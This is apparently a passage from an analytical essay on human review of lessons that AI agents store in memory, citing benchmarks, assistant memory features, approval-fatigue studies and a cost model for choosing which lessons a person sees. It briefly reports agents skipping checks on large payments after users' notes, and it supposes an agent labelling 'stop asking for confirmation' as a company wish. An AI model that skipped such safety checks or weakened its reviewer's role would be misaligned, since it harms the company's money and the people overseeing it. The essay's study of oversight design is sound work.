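Asgari and colleagues conclude that the labels help a little either way. The evidence for the first route is weaker than its narrow interval suggests. Each of the five simulated workplaces had its own set of judges, and the labels changed only the set for the online shop. Most of the gain came from the app tasks, where the labels changed no judges (3.2 points, compared with 0.8 in customer service). The model also wrote new judges for every repeat without labels, but kept one set throughout with them. The two-point gain may therefore reflect a set of judges that happened to be better. The second route's gain is larger but could easily be zero.

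More labels might not have helped either. When the researchers gave their own versions of ACE the true result of every task, the agent solved 80.4%, slightly less than with its own grades (81.6% and 83.6% in the two versions). These differences are within the noise, but they suggest that the quality of the grades didn't limit this kind of memory on tasks the agent already solved four times out of five.

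A real expert would be less accurate than the benchmark labels. If she is right about nine attempts in ten, there is only a 35% chance that all ten of her verdicts are right. Four verdicts are also a weak check on a judge, because a judge that agrees with her only 70% of the time would still match all four in 24% of cases. In customer service, she can at least compare the agent's action with the company's policy, but in a negotiation, her verdict of "good deal" would be partly a guess, and the agent would store it as if it were a benchmark label.

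### Lessons written by people and by agents

Skills offer a larger comparison between people's knowledge and the agent's own. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when its description seems relevant to the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested skills chosen and checked by people on 87 tasks in areas such as science, finance and office work. Averaged over 18 combinations of model and agent software, they raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. With three of these combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills first:

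| Agent | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves, but this is weak evidence about lessons from experience because the agent wrote each skill after reading the task and before completing it. *SkillGenBench* (2026) raises a related objection that the agent uses such a skill immediately on the one task it wrote it for, so the test doesn't measure how well agents build a lasting library. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills it had been given. In others, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found that self-written skills usually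 didn't help with investment tasks either. It suggests that they might do better if agents could test and correct them over many episodes, but it did not try this.

In one case, an agent turned a guess into a rule. The task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The agent's skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a conversion, which made the answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. But ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the check to accept millimetres as well. The person who wrote that skill may therefore have known the checker's convention better than the agent did, without knowing the physics any better.

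Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found more of this when they compared the benchmark's tasks, skills and checks line by line. One task asks for a distance and accepts only answers within ten metres of the reference. Of the three methods they tried, only one map projection gave an accepted answer, and the skill named that projection but the task did not. Three tasks had gaps of this kind, and skills raised their success rates by an average of 75 points. Excluding those tasks lowered the average gain in Zhang and Long's data only from 18.7 to 16.1 points. Li and colleagues had also rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions, so the average overstates how much a typical human-written skill would help.

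Most of the examples of useful human knowledge here are conventions and sources, such as which flood threshold an agency uses or how to save a spreadsheet so that its formulas show results. People can learn these from documents or from seeing a file fail to open. They are closer to "this supplier never ships in August" than to "low openings bring prices down", and the benchmark gives no reason to expect people to be as far ahead on lessons like the second.

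People can also lose their advantage when an agent has a verifier to learn from. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let an agent improve its skills against scored tasks, trying at most four revisions of each. With GPT-6 Luna, the agent solved 60.7% of 83 SkillsBench tasks using the improved skills and 56.4% using human-curated ones. Without a verifier, it couldn't have told which revision to keep.

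*Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites SkillsBench in arguing that agents should put more effort into managing lessons than into writing them. But its curator is a model that uses market returns to decide which trading rules to retire. A human curator in the purchasing department would have no such returns.

### How much can an approval certify?

Experts who judge research have years of practice but still often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on 26% of 166 papers in 2014 and 23% of 882 in 2021.

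These figures limit how closely one committee's verdict can follow a paper's true quality. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree on a quarter. Both then accept 12.5% of all papers, whereas two committees deciding at random would both accept 6.25%. The correlation between their verdicts is

(0.125 − 0.0625) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 1/3.

If the committees agree only because both can recognise good papers to some extent, the correlation of each verdict with true quality is the square root of this, about 0.58. If a quarter of the papers are truly good, then

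0.25 + 0.58 × 0.75 ≈ 68%

of the papers that one committee accepts are good. That is hardly more than the two-thirds that a lesson needed in the earlier break-even example, and it is a best case. Shared fashions would also make committees agree, and the link with quality would then be weaker. A single manager who approves a lesson between two meetings probably does worse than a committee.

A second, independent opinion helps a lot. Under the same assumptions, about 93% of the papers that both committees accept are good, although fewer than half of the good papers get past both. Two people who have read the same persuasive summary by the agent aren't independent in this sense, so each should see the record of the deal before the agent's explanation.

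Experts' scores may be even less informative about what happens later. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reanalyzed it in 2021 and found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers did not predict how often other researchers cited those papers. An approval can therefore show that a paper passed review, or that a manager was content with a lesson, but it is weak evidence that the lesson works.

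### What widely used assistants ask their users

In their developers' documentation from 2025 and early 2026, four widely used assistants gave people very different parts to play:

| Assistant | Who decides what to store | What a person can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, Cognition's coding agent | Devin suggests an entry, and a person accepts, edits or dismisses it | View, edit and delete entries |
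| Claude Code | Claude, without asking for approval | Open, edit or delete the notes, which are ordinary text files, or switch the feature off |
| GitHub Copilot | Copilot, which attaches references to the code that supports each memory | Owners of the code repository can view and delete memories, which expire after 28 days |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT, or the user by asking it to remember something | View and delete saved memories, or switch them off |

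Only Devin asked people before saving a memory. The others relied on people to look through the memory later, and somebody who doesn't know that an agent has stored a bad lesson has little reason to look. ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations that didn't appear in the list of saved memories, and deleting a conversation didn't delete the memories saved from it.

To make up for the missing approval, Copilot compares each memory with the code it refers to before using it, and drops the memory if the two no longer match. This works for statements such as "these two files must change together". But a rule about opening offers that pointed to the contract would pass this check, and meet MemGuard's requirement for a cited passage, even if the rule were wrong.

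### Approval fatigue

Asking first works only if the person reads the question. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission to act. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. Anthropic also found that people turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions when they were new to the tool and more than 40% once they were experienced. Probably some had learned when to trust the agent and others had grown tired of the prompts.

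Medical researchers have studied the problem for longer, in software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that doctors became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. The easy response to an alert is to dismiss it, while the easy response to an agent's proposed memory may be to accept it, but in both cases people stop weighing each one.

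A reviewer also misses more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An agent that filters its lessons well therefore makes its reviewer's job harder, because after many sound lessons she expects the next to be sound too.

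Tired users can also teach an agent bad lessons. In *The Memory Trap*, users told the agent to stop asking about small chores, and the resulting notes led Claude models to skip checks on large payments.

### Which ten of 100 lessons should a person see?

Suppose the purchasing agent has collected 100 candidate lessons, and the head of purchasing has half an hour to review them. She could give each lesson 18 seconds, or give ten of them three minutes each. Reviewing ten is better only if the agent picks the right ones.

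Let p be the chance that a lesson is right. Let G be the total gain from all its expected uses if it is right, and H the total loss if it is wrong, up to the point where somebody notices, including any harm that nobody can undo. Expected use raises both G and H. Reversibility lowers H, because the agent can drop a reversible lesson after a few bad results. Without a person, the break-even rule tells the agent to store the lesson if pG is larger than (1 − p)H and to refuse it otherwise. A perfect answer from the reviewer would be worth

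the smaller of pG and (1 − p)H,

since this is the average cost of the mistakes the agent would make by following the rule alone. All the figures below are illustrative and in euros.

| Kind of lesson | Number | p | G | H | Agent's choice alone | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts already checked against a document | 40 | 98% | 200 | 100 | Store | 2 |
| Small habits with quick results, such as the wording of a subject line | 25 | 50% | 100 | 20 | Store | 10 |
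| Advice for rare situations | 15 | 50% | 30 | 60 | Refuse | 15 |
| Skipping a safety step, such as confirming bank details | 5 | 90% | 50 | 20,000 | Refuse | 45 |
| The company's wishes, inferred from a remark | 7 | 70% | 1,500 | 2,000 | Store | 600 |
| Claims that a negotiating tactic works | 8 | 30% | 2,000 | 8,000 | Refuse | 600 |

The last row applies the earlier figures for the 30% rule, including the risk of losing a supplier, to eight purchases.

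Sorting by H alone would give five places to the safety steps, five to tactics and none to the company's wishes. But the agent hardly needs a person's help with the safety steps, because it can refuse all five and the company loses only about 45 euros of saved time on each. A person's attention is worth most where wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing would both be expensive.

The table still treats the reviewer as infallible. If she approves a share s of right lessons and a share ℓ of wrong ones, then showing her a lesson that the agent would otherwise refuse is worth

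p·s·G − (1 − p)·ℓ·H.

Suppose she approves 70% of the right tactics and 50% of the wrong ones, because most of them sound sensible. Reviewing a tactic then costs the company an average of 2,380 euros more than refusing it. She would have to approve fewer than 7.5% of the wrong tactics for her review to pay off. But she knows what the company wants. If she approves 95% of the right lessons about its wishes and 5% of the wrong ones, her review gains the company about 520 euros per lesson over the agent's default of storing them.

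So the agent should show her all seven lessons about the company's wishes, which together gain about 3,600 euros. On average, ten lessons picked at random would include fewer than one of these seven.

The agent could use two of the three remaining places to ask about the most valuable tactics, but with questions she can answer. She could only guess whether opening 30% below the asking price works. She does know how much risk the company will accept and which sellers it needs, so the agent could ask, "May I try it on purchases under 5,000 euros, from sellers we could do without?" If she agrees, the agent should store her answer as permission for a trial, because a later session could easily mistake "approved" for "confirmed".

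The last place should go to a lesson picked at random from those the agent stored without asking. After 20 such reviews, the agent can check its estimate of how many of these lessons are right. If 98% were right, the chance of finding three or more errors would be less than 1%, so three errors would suggest that an estimate of 98% is too high. Occasionally planting a false lesson would test the reviewer in the same way.

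The ranking depends on the agent's guesses of p, G and H, and the agent could badly underestimate H, as the agents in *The Memory Trap* show. It might also classify "stop asking for confirmation" as one of the company's wishes, which are stored by default. The company should therefore set the rule for payments, deletions and private data in advance instead of relying on the agent's estimate.
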